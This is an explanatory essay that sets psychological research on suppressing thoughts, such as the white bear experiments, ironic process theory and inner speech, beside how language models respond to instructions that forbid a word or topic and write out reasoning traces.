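# What research on suppressing human thoughts suggests about directing machine reasoning

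## What are thought suppression, inner speech and a model's reasoning trace?

Thought suppression is the deliberate attempt to keep a particular thought out of mind. Psychologists often study it by asking volunteers not to think of a white bear, and the volunteers tend to report that the thought keeps coming back. People now make similar requests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user might ask for a plan for a day in Paris that doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Because both requests name the thing they forbid, people might expect a model to have the same trouble as the volunteers.

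That expectation needs to be tested, and the result has some practical importance because developers use instructions of this kind to keep models away from unsafe topics and unwanted writing styles. But we first have to decide what it would mean for a model to "think of" the tower, which requires some vocabulary from psychology and machine learning.

### The psychology

*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) defines suppression as a deliberate attempt to push unwanted content out of consciousness or keep it from entering, made when the thought is likely to intrude or has just intruded. Avoiding a street because it brings back a bad memory does not count. A person can suppress a thought by trying to block it or by thinking about something else, which researchers call thought substitution. The Paris request can also be phrased either way. "Leave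 out the Eiffel Tower" is a prohibition, while "spend the day along the canals" keeps the tower out of the plan without naming it.

Inner speech is the experience of talking silently to oneself, as when someone repeats a phone number until they can write it down. It is only one form of thinking, since people also think in images or without any sense of words, and they differ considerably in how much of their thinking feels like talking. The idea comes up with language models because some of them write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, and this text can read much like a person talking to themselves. That resemblance does not show whether the two are alike in other ways.

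Verbal overshadowing occurs when describing something in words makes a person worse at a task that is hard to put into words. In the textbook case, a witness who writes a description of a robber's face may later do worse at picking the robber out of a line-up than a witness who wrote nothing. The effect is relevant to a different kind of request to a model, that it write out its reasoning.

### How a language model writes

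A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. If c stands for the prompt and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens that follow, the probability of a whole phrase is a product:

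p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the prompt appears to the right of every bar. If the prompt contains the words "do not mention the Eiffel Tower", the probabilities of the plan's first token and its five-hundredth both depend on those words.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measure this quantity directly in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. One of their prompts asks for a piece about a trip to Paris, forbids the word "Eiffel", and continues with filler text. They then measure the probability that the forbidden word comes right after the filler. They use only forbidden words that are single tokens, so the product has just one factor. They report the result as surprisal, −log₂ p, which is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of one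 in 1,024 has 10. The model doesn't have to write anything, which makes the measure far more sensitive than counting words. A ban could triple the probability of "Eiffel" from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, and someone reading the finished pieces would almost never see the difference.

To get from the text to the probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A pattern across the list can carry information about a tower or a bear, though usually no single number stands for either.

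To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, built theirs from contrasting texts. For the white bear, a positive example has the bear walking across a frozen landscape, a negative one has a seal beside the shoreline, and a deliberately hard negative has an unnamed large animal moving through snow. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

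score = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the logistic function that squeezes the result. A high score means that the activations resemble those the model computes on texts about the bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that it does not show that the model uses this information.

### The trace and the answer

Reasoning models write out some working before they answer. They generate this working one token at a time, like any other text, and it becomes part of the earlier text on which the answer depends. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reasoning trace as the tokens between the special markers that open and close this working, and the main response as everything after it. These markers divide the output by format and don't show where the computation happens. Some companies hide the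 trace from their customers. Kwon and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o-series because, in October 2025, those companies' programming interfaces did not supply the traces the study needed, so their results come from six open models.

In one of their examples, they told DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, to reason in fewer than five words and asked it for 10 + 5. Its trace began with a sentence about the user wanting short reasoning, which alone broke the limit. Its answer was just 15, so anyone who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong.

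The Paris request can therefore succeed or fail in more than one place. The finished plan may leave out the tower while the trace mentions it, for example in the line "no Eiffel Tower, so start at the Louvre". Such a mention repeats the forbidden words in the text that conditions every later token. The activations may also represent the concept even when neither the trace nor the plan contains the word.

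Researchers can study a model's activations separately from the words it writes by keeping those words the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment in which the model was told to copy a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The sentence is the same in both cases, so any difference has to be in the activations. The experimenters measured how closely the direction of the activations matched that of a pattern they had previously extracted for the word.

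Even at the level of words, banning a word is different from banning a topic. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The description may never contain the word and still be full of chopping and cutting boards. A plan for Paris that is supposed to leave out the Eiffel Tower could recommend the view of "the city's famous iron landmark", which would pass a search for "Eiffel" but annoy the person who asked for the plan. The two kinds of ban need different checks, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

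### Instructing, training and blocking

An instruction is text in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it stops working once the text is removed.

OpenAI has used both training and prompting to curb a single habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The scoring system used to train that personality had favoured creature metaphors, and the habit then spread to responses where the personality was switched off. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the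 cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to the developer prompt of Codex, its coding tool. A developer prompt is text that a developer places before the user's own. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

Only the instruction has the same structure as the white bear request. A model that rarely brings up goblins because of its training has no ban to follow, so it is more like a person who seldom thinks about goblins anyway. An experiment that removes a habit through training therefore does not test the psychology of suppression, however well the training works.

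Blocking is different again because it acts on the choice of the next token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes software that lowered the scores of tokens such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" just before a small reasoning model made that choice. The model had received no instruction about these tokens. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems barely changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Blocking is something like putting a hand over a person's mouth. It doesn't change the activations that made "wait" likely at that step, but it does affect later ones because the text continues differently.

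### Matching the measures

Psychologists cannot observe a thought directly either. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had volunteers speak their thoughts aloud and ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Per five-minute period, the 17 who began by suppressing the thought averaged 4.71 bell rings without mentioning the bear, 1.36 rings with a mention, and 0.23 mentions without a ring. Counting only spoken mentions would have missed about three quarters of the bear thoughts these volunteers reported.

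The bell is also an imperfect measure because the volunteer decides when to ring it. Niczyporuk points out that it is unclear whether a thought about the bear's teeth or a passing memory of the instruction counts. Probes have a similar problem. A prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", and a probe may detect only those words.

Reaction times don't depend on volunteers deciding whether to report a thought. *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* reports an experiment that timed people as they named the colours of words, since a word already on someone's mind should slow the naming. Another of its experiments gave people prompts such as "home" and counted how often, under time pressure, they replied with the target word "house". This is about as close as a test on people comes to measuring the probability of a next word. Niczyporuk notes that when researchers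 have checked whether these less direct measures correlate with people's own reports, such as ringing a bell, they have often not found the expected relationship.

The table sets the human measures beside their nearest counterparts in a model.

| In people | In a model | Assumption behind the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reports | Words written in the trace or the answer | Writing a word is like saying aloud what is in mind |
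| Bell presses | Probe scores | A concept that a probe can detect is like a thought that a person notices |
| Reaction times to the forbidden word | Probability of the forbidden word | Both reflect how readily the word comes up |
| Time taken over a problem | Length of the reasoning trace | Tokens are a measure of effort, as seconds are |

Every row is an assumption that experiments have to test. Researchers have tested the last one directly, with mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens in models' traces with the time people took on the same items. Longer items take longer to read (length and response time had a correlation of 0.669), so the analysis first removed the effect of length. A relationship remained and was highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models. *Pseudowords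 as probes* (2026) made a similar comparison using tasks with invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that slowed people down, but the results did not support a general correspondence across models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computational cost and suggests that the depth of processing behind each token may be a better one. It would be rash to assume that a pairing found on one task holds on another where nobody has tested it.

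A classifier that works on brain scans is a closer human counterpart to probe scores than the bell is. UNSW's *Can't get you outta my head* (2020), the university's account of its own researchers' work, describes volunteers who tried to suppress thoughts of fruit or vegetables while an algorithm told the two apart from activity in the visual cortex. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, took this to mean that the cortex seemed to be producing thoughts without the volunteers' awareness. *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation* used a classifier to look for unpleasant scenes that people had memorised and then repeatedly kept from recalling, and found that the brain's reactivation of those scenes fell. The first study looked at images during the attempt to suppress them and the second at memories that people had practised suppressing, so the results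 need not conflict, but drawing a single prediction about probe scores from them would mean choosing one study over the other.

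## Does trying not to think of something bring it to mind?

In the original white bear experiments, volunteers had far fewer thoughts of the bear while suppressing it than while trying to think of it. The surprising result was a surge in these thoughts afterwards, once the volunteers were free to think of the bear again. These results don't quite support the popular lesson that trying not to think of something makes a person think of it more. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people can keep a thought away for a few minutes if nothing else is competing for their attention, but have left the surge afterwards in some doubt.

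### The white bear experiments

Wegner and colleagues took the idea from a story about Dostoyevsky, who is supposed to have challenged his brother not to think of a white bear, leaving him perplexed for a long while. In their first experiment, 34 undergraduates each sat alone with a tape recorder and practised thinking aloud for five minutes. Half of them then kept talking for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell each time they did. They then spent five minutes trying to think of one, again ringing the bell each time they did. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

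Adding up the three kinds of signal (a ring, a mention, or both together) gives the average number of bear thoughts in each five-minute period.

| Group | While suppressing | While trying to think of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Suppressed second | 7.27 | 16.38 |

Both groups thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to, so suppression was clearly imperfect. But students who began by suppressing averaged 6.30 bear thoughts, compared with 16.38 for students who began by trying to think of the bear. Immediate enhancement would mean that suppression produced more bear thoughts than just hearing about a bear would have. We can't tell whether it did, because the experiment had no group that heard about the bear and was then free to think about anything.

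The right-hand column shows the rebound. Students who had just spent five minutes suppressing thoughts of the bear then thought of it about a third more often than students who began by thinking about it, a statistically significant difference. They also rang the bell more often as this second period went on. In every other period, in both groups, the ringing slowed down, as one might expect if the students were getting bored.

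In the recordings, many of the students said early on that they would just think of something else. This worked while they were talking, but the bear tended to come back when they finished a sentence and fell silent. Wegner and colleagues explained this by noting that "not a white bear" gives a person nothing in particular to think about. The person turns to the light switch, loses interest, and moves on to some other object. When they run out of objects, they have to recall the task, which brings back the bear. By then they also faintly associate the light switch and everything else in the room with the bear, so these things remind them of it once the ban ends, a process Wegner and colleagues called negative cuing.

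If that is right, a single distractor should leave fewer reminders. The second experiment, which had usable recordings from 49 students, added a third group. These students were told not to think of a white bear, and to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. When later asked to think about bears, they averaged 21.00 bear thoughts. This was significantly fewer than the 34.05 averaged by students who had suppressed the thought without a distractor, and much closer to the 15.47 averaged by students who hadn't yet suppressed it.

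The car helped much less with suppression itself. Students in that group still averaged 5.94 thoughts of the bear during the five minutes when they were supposed to avoid it, which was not a reliable reduction. Negative cuing would predict that the students who talked most about the Volkswagen would have the fewest bear thoughts later. They did not, although 17 people are too few to settle the matter. The instruction also combined a ban with a distractor. No group received a pure replacement instruction, which would have asked for thoughts about a red Volkswagen without mentioning the bear.

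### Ironic process theory

In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed a more general theory of why attempts at mental control go wrong. It applies to moods and sleep as well as to thoughts, but the white bear is the easiest case to follow.

According to the theory, someone trying not to think of the bear uses two mental processes. The operating process is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about, such as dinner or next summer's holiday. The monitoring process checks for signs of the bear, which would mean the attempt is failing. *When the Antidote is the Poison*, Wegner's 1997 summary of the theory, describes this check as unconscious and automatic. When the monitoring process detects the bear, it sets off another search.

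Checking for thoughts of a bear also makes them come to mind more easily. This hardly matters as long as the person keeps finding other things to think about. But if the person also has to remember nine digits, the digits take up attention needed to search for distracting thoughts, which become harder to find. The check for the bear needs almost no attention, so it continues as before. The bear is still just as easy to bring to mind, but there are fewer distracting thoughts to keep it out, and the person ends up thinking about it. Niczyporuk describes how the theory explains rebound in a similar way. When the person stops trying to suppress the thought, the search stops too, but the thought is still highly accessible.

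Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, argued that watching for errors lets people avoid the worst outcome in most situations, but makes those errors more likely under stress, time pressure or distraction. The theory therefore predicts that suppression works for people with attention to spare and backfires for people without it. Relaxed volunteers who manage to avoid thinking of the bear are not evidence against it.

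Wegner and Erber had already tested the part about load in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992), using word association and colour naming. Under time pressure, people who were trying not to think of "house" responded with it to prompts such as "home" even more often than people who were trying to think of it. In the colour-naming experiment, people took longer to name the colour of a word when they were suppressing that word under load than when they had no load or were concentrating on it.

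Moods behaved in much the same way. In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. Those with no other task succeeded, but those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction.

Psychologists have also looked for rebound in stereotyping. Macrae, Bodenhausen, Milne and Jetten (1994) found that people who had tried to suppress a stereotype later thought in more stereotyped ways than people who had not. Monteith, Sherman and Devine argued in 1998 that this happens only in some circumstances, and that a person's level of prejudice and current goals probably both affect it. Kennedy (2009), in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, pointed out that experimenters had typically chosen groups with negative stereotypes or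 groups, such as skinheads, that people may feel entitled to stereotype. In *The roles of motivation and ability in controlling the consequences*, people who had suppressed a racial stereotype later applied it to someone whose race they didn't know, but not to a member of the stereotyped group, with whom they presumably had more reason to be careful.

### The meta-analyses

Individual suppression experiments often disagree. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) pooled the controlled studies in a meta-analysis that shares its main title with the 1987 paper. They found a small to moderate rebound, which varied with the thought and how it was counted. During suppression, suppressors had fewer of the unwanted thoughts, the opposite of immediate enhancement. The meta-analysis did not test suppression under cognitive load, when the theory predicts that suppression will backfire.

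Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, separated the studies with load from those without. They found 31 suitable studies and put the results on a common scale, Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ is the average amount of the target thought among people told to suppress it, M₂ is the average among people told to concentrate on it, and SD is the two groups' pooled standard deviation. A positive d means the suppressors had more of the thought. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

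| When researchers measured the thought | No load | Load during suppression |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| After suppression | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) |

A d of −1.38 is very large. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen suppressor would have less of the thought than a randomly chosen concentrator about 84% of the time. With load the sign flips, and the suppressor would have more of it about 60% of the time. Ironic process theory predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence for the theory.

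The 0.34 effect is weaker evidence for immediate enhancement than it looks, because it comes from comparing suppressors with people told to concentrate on the target thought. Wang and colleagues left out studies that compared suppressors with people who could think about anything they liked. They reasoned that concentrating, like suppressing, is an effortful attempt at control that can fail under mental load, and they noted that concentrators do have fewer target thoughts under load. So the effect may reflect both suppressors thinking of the target more and concentrators thinking of it less. It doesn't show whether someone under load would have been better off not trying to suppress the thought.

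There is also some doubt about whether load makes the difference. Wang and colleagues observed that the load studies that found enhancement mostly used indirect measures such as reaction times. The one load study that did not find it asked people to report their own thoughts, and people told not to think about something may not admit every lapse. Most of these studies also put all their participants under load, so the comparison is between different experiments rather than between people randomly assigned to load or no load.

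Rebound is much smaller, at d = 0.19. In random pairs of one person who had suppressed a thought and one who had concentrated on it, the suppressor would later have the thought more often in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rebound in the first white bear experiment was about four times as large, roughly d = 0.77 when converted from its test statistic. Striking first results from small samples often shrink in later studies. The figure for rebound after suppression under load comes from only three estimates, so its confidence interval is too wide to be of much use.

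Even 0.19 may be too high. Small studies that find little or no effect often go unpublished, which inflates the published average, and Wang and colleagues found signs of this. After they corrected for it, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the effects during suppression still were. They warned that such corrections are unreliable when studies vary as much as these do, and called for large preregistered replications. Niczyporuk calculated that 18% of the comparisons in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 one showed the opposite of a rebound. If suppression had no after-effect, we would expect about 50%.

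Experiments that copied the 1987 design have a further problem with task order. One group thinks about the bear in the first period and the other in the second, so a difference between them could come from how long each group had already spent on the experiment. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advised caution about rebound effects from such studies.

### Other explanations of rebound

The average may be close to zero because rebound doesn't exist, or because it occurs only under conditions that many of the experiments didn't meet. Explanations of rebound are still useful because each implies different conditions under which it would occur.

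Negative cuing implies that someone who suppresses a thought in one room and then moves to another should have less of a rebound, because they have left most of the reminders behind. Wegner and colleagues thought this might be why old worries sometimes ease when people travel.

Another possibility is reactance, the urge to do something because it is forbidden. Wegner and colleagues rejected this explanation in 1987. An order to think about a white bear also restricts people's freedom, so it ought to make them keener to avoid the bear afterwards. Yet students who began with that order were no better at suppression than the others, averaging 7.27 bear thoughts against the others' 6.30. However, in the experiments in *Taming the white bear* (2023), people suppressed the thought more successfully when the pressure created by a ban was reduced. The paper suggests that people who give themselves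 permission to think a forbidden thought may be able to suppress it even under cognitive load.

Reactance is a weaker explanation when nobody has given an order. *The spontaneous suppression of racial stereotypes* describes an experiment in which some people were told to suppress their stereotypes of African Americans and others did so without being told. Both groups then rated a person who behaved in an ambiguously hostile way as more hostile than a control group did.

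Liberman and Förster proposed that people who keep thinking of the bear despite trying not to may infer that they want to think about it, and then act on that supposed wish when the ban ends. If so, telling people beforehand that everyone finds the task hard should shrink the rebound, because they would no longer take failure as a sign that they want to think about the bear.

The 1987 paper contains some evidence against a similar idea, that people who fail to suppress a thought infer that they want to think it. If that were so, those who fail most should rebound most. Among the students who suppressed first, the correlation between bear thoughts during suppression and bear thoughts afterwards was −0.10 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. But with 17 students in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation.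 Niczyporuk credits Liberman and Förster's account with explaining some findings that ironic process theory has difficulty explaining, and concludes that no single theory fits all the data, largely because the data are so inconsistent.

Negative cuing requires only a memory that forms associations. Reactance requires someone who resents being told what to do, and Liberman and Förster's account requires someone who draws conclusions about their own desires, so both are harder to apply to a language model.

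### Evidence that suppression can work

A separate line of research, which Anderson and Green began in 2001, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their think/no-think task, people first learn several dozen pairs of items, usually words, such as "carpet" and "lemon". Next, they see the first item of some pairs on a screen many times, for a few seconds each time. For some of these pairs they are told to recall the second item, and for others to keep it out of mind. A third set of pairs is left out of this phase and serves as a baseline. Finally, people take a surprise memory test on every pair.

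According to *Controlling unwanted memories*, a 2025 review, the instructions require people to stop "lemon" from entering consciousness, not just to avoid saying it. They must also keep their eyes on "carpet" the whole time so that they can't succeed by looking away.

People usually remember the suppressed words a little less well than the baseline words, which they also learned but then left alone. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, people recalled 95% of baseline words and 89.7% of suppressed ones. In *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*, the figures were 87% and 82.5%. *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life* used objects as cues for scenes, and people identified 99% of the baseline scenes and 93% of the suppressed ones. They also recalled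 an average of 11.12 details of the baseline scenes and 9.76 of the suppressed ones.

Niczyporuk notes that the forgetting persists when experimenters pay people for every correct answer, which suggests that participants aren't just pretending to forget to please the experimenters. The forgetting also tends to appear, though less dependably, when the test uses a new cue, such as "fruit" and the letter L in place of "carpet". If suppression had only weakened the link between "carpet" and "lemon", people should still recall "lemon" when given a new cue. Anderson and his collaborators take this as a sign that people inhibit the memory itself, and brain scans are consistent with that view. During suppression, activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex accompanies reduced activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in retrieving memories.

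Thought substitution also causes forgetting in this task, but this may be partly because the substitute interferes with recall of the original word.

Two meta-analyses, by Clark and colleagues and by Stramaccia and colleagues, found a small to moderate forgetting effect in healthy people. Stramaccia and colleagues found no significant effect in people with psychological disorders or symptoms of them. Some laboratories have failed to find the effect in healthy people too. *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength* lists an experiment by Bulevich and colleagues among the contrary results, and several more have followed. Niczyporuk judges that null results are less common here than in white bear research and that publication bias looks less serious. A registered replication across many laboratories was still under way in December 2025 and should provide a better test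 than any existing experiment.

Word pairs are very different from the thoughts people want to be rid of. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, studied thoughts closer to these. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked 120 adults in 16 countries to list feared, neutral and hopeful future events and choose a cue word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. When a cue appeared for four seconds, participants had to recognise the event it stood for and then block any further thought or image of it. They did this 36 times for every suppressed event.

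People who spent three days suppressing their fears showed little sign of rebound, which they should have shown if it were a serious risk. After training, only one of the 120 participants recalled more details of the suppressed events than before. Six of the 61 who had suppressed fears found those fears more vivid, but five said the same of fears they had not suppressed, so suppression is unlikely to have been the reason. On average, participants remembered suppressed events less well than unsuppressed ones, and reported that the suppressed events had become less vivid and less upsetting.

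After three months, people no longer remembered suppressed events any worse than baseline ones, but they still showed no rebound. The effects on mental health were mixed. Immediately after training, people who had suppressed fears had improved more on a combined measure than those who had suppressed neutral events, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Three months later, the two groups no longer differed on that measure, although the people who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training. The people who were most anxious at the start improved the most and kept more of that improvement.

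Mamat and Anderson argued that this challenged the long-standing clinical view that suppressing thoughts does harm. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) builds on their results to suggest that suppression could be one option for people with traumatic memories. But only 11 of the participants who suppressed fears had symptoms that pointed to post-traumatic stress disorder, which is a small group to base treatment on. Established therapies for the disorder get patients to confront the memory, and much more evidence supports them.

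The clinical view relies heavily on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire whose scores rise with depression, anxiety and many other problems. Niczyporuk points out that some of its items are about trying to suppress thoughts, while others are about unwanted thoughts that keep coming back. When researchers score these separately, the items about recurring thoughts usually account for the link with symptoms. People troubled by intrusive thoughts also have more reason to try to suppress them, so even a correlation between suppression and symptoms wouldn't show which causes the other.

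### Why the two tasks disagree

Both bodies of research find that suppression partly works while people are doing it. Without added mental load, people told not to think of a white bear think of it much less than people told to concentrate on it. In the think/no-think task, unwanted words intrude less often as people keep practising. Niczyporuk and a co-author also found that people who had more intrusions in one task tended to have more in the other, at least while they were practising the think/no-think task, so the two tasks probably draw on some of the same abilities.

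The disagreement is about what happens after suppression, where the tasks measure different things. A white bear experiment typically counts how often a thought comes up once people are free to have it, or when the experimenter asks for it. A think/no-think experiment tests whether people can recall something when they try. A person could easily become worse at recalling that "carpet" went with "lemon" and still think about white bears after being told not to.

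The studies also differ in what they compare suppression with. The think/no-think baseline consists of items that people learned and then left alone, which approximates what would have happened without any suppression. The 2020 meta-analysis of white bear studies compared suppression with deliberate concentration. White bear volunteers also have to hold off one thought continuously for several minutes, finding their own distractions when their attention wanders. In the think/no-think task, each attempt lasts a few seconds, and people repeat it many times with about a dozen different items. That is probably easier to keep up, and it gives them practice.

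Anderson and Huddleston think another difference matters most. White bear instructions name the thing to avoid, so people have to keep the bear out of mind while remembering that they are avoiding it. In the think/no-think task, the screen shows only "carpet", and "lemon" never appears in the instruction. Niczyporuk accepts that naming something brings it to mind but doesn't think this makes suppression fail, since volunteers who are not under cognitive load largely manage to avoid thinking of the bear. People doing the think/no-think task also sometimes know what they are avoiding, because "lemon" comes to mind anyway, and pushing it out again can itself lead to forgetting. Still, Niczyporuk allows that suppression might be easier when nobody mentions the unwanted thing.

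## Is a reasoning trace a kind of inner speech?

If a model's reasoning trace were a kind of inner speech, research on people who talk to themselves silently might help predict what happens when someone tells a model how to reason. But a trace is more like thinking aloud, or working on paper. The volunteers in the first white bear experiment spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder, and a transcript of one of those recordings would look much like a trace, since both double back and comment on the task. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a model's answer can depend on things that don't appear in its trace.

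### How people talk to themselves

In their review of the field, *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) credit much of the theory to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that inner speech begins as conversation. For example, a parent talks a small child through a jigsaw. Later the child does the jigsaw alone, giving the instructions aloud, which psychologists call private speech. Eventually the child gives the instructions silently, as inner speech.

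The American behaviourist John B. Watson had supposed that children's speech to themselves gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Vygotsky thought it also changes form. In his account, sentences shrink to something like notes, because the thinker already knows what they are about, and words pick up private associations. For someone with an interview on Friday, the word "interview" might stand for both the worry and the need to prepare.

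Studies of children support part of this account. Private speech is most common at about age five and then declines, while signs of silent speech such as lip movements increase. Fernyhough later distinguished condensed inner speech, which is note-like, from expanded inner speech, which keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of conversation. He proposed that people normally use the condensed form and expand it under stress or when a task is hard. If a typical trace is inner speech, it would have to be the expanded kind, because it is written in full sentences.

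In *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (2013), Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey doubt that inner speech is usually condensed. Their participants carry a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before the sound, and researchers interview them about it within 24 hours. One woman had just noticed a Thai restaurant and was silently saying "Thai food!" enthusiastically. The researchers found clipped phrases like hers relatively uncommon.

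They also found that people spend much less time talking to themselves than many theorists have assumed. On average, inner speech occurred in about 23% of the sampled moments, a figure from Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), though individuals ranged from almost none to nearly all the time. In about 22% of moments, people had a definite thought without any words or images. One woman, for example, was wondering whether a friend would be driving his car or his truck, without saying either word to herself or picturing either vehicle.

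An earlier beeper study by Klinger and Cox reported a figure of 75% for inner talk. Hurlburt and colleagues attribute this to its method. The study asked people to report everything back to the earliest thought they could remember well, and gave them no practice in telling a wordless thought from a spoken one. Beginners often report that they were "saying" something to themselves, but can't supply the words when the interviewer asks. However, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough mention that repeated interviews may also change the experiences people report. The people who carried the beepers also weren't a representative sample. The exact average deserves little weight, though the differences between people look too large to be an artifact of the method.

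Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether those differences affect what people can do. They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, chosen from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire. The group with less inner speech remembered words less well. After seeing five dissimilar words, they typed an average of 3.69 in the correct position, compared with 4.19 for the other group. They were also less accurate at judging whether the names of two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, rhymed. But they were just as good at alternating between addition and subtraction, even when they had to remember which came next, and at telling apart similar silhouettes of cats and dogs.

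Some participants talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks. Among them, people with little inner speech did about as well as people with a lot, which suggests that talking aloud can substitute for inner speech. If so, writing might too. But the participants chose for themselves whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about this result because their sample was small for detecting such an effect.

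People with little inner speech may also have found substitutes for it. Nedergaard, quoted by the University of Copenhagen (2024), says some participants tapped their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for the other. In a commentary on the study, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether. The low group consisted of people who scored at the lower end of the questionnaire, so it may not have included anyone with no inner speech.

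### What happens when people can't talk to themselves

Experimenters study what inner speech is for by asking people to do a task while repeating something irrelevant, such as the days of the week. Psychologists call this articulatory suppression, although the participants aren't trying to suppress a thought. The repetition occupies the processes that produce speech, which makes it hard to talk silently to oneself. Careful experiments also include a condition in which people tap a foot or a spatial pattern, to separate the effect of losing inner speech from the general difficulty of doing two things at once.

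People reliably remember words less well when they have to say something else at the same time. In the most influential model of working memory, the sound of a word fades within one or two seconds unless the person silently repeats it, which is hard to do while talking.

How much blocking inner speech disrupts task switching depends on the cues people have. In experiments that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, blocking adults' inner speech made it harder for them to alternate between arithmetic rules. The effect shrank when they saw an explicit cue for which rule to use. In a follow-up, the effect appeared when the cue was a single letter, such as S for "shape", but not when the cue was the whole word. Making the tasks harder didn't change the effect. Inner speech seems to have reminded people which task to do, so they didn't need it when the cue was clear enough.

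Results on planning are less consistent. Researchers often test planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move rings between poles to match a pattern. In one experiment, children solved fewer puzzles while their inner speech was blocked, but not while they were tapping a foot. Adults whose inner speech was blocked needed more moves in one study, but another study found no effect. The puzzle is mainly spatial, and adults may be able to hold enough of it in mind without words.

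The methods for blocking inner speech vary too much for close comparison. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, reviewed 147 studies and found that participants repeated anything from "la" to "December" or "753". Some spoke aloud, others whispered or mouthed the words, and the required speed varied. Repeating a long number takes up more working memory than repeating a syllable, so some of these tasks add cognitive load as well as blocking inner speech.

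The same problem affects research on ironic process theory. People who have to rehearse a nine-digit number probably can't use inner speech for much else. When their attempts at mental control fail, the cause could be a shortage of attention, as Wegner proposed, or the loss of inner speech that might have helped them. A nonverbal load condition would help separate these explanations.

### Does thinking need language?

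In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that thinking doesn't require language. The brain's language areas respond strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but little when the same people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost almost all their language through brain damage can still do sums and play chess, which should be impossible if those activities depend on language. Other people speak fluently but have severe difficulty reasoning, so language doesn't guarantee good thinking.

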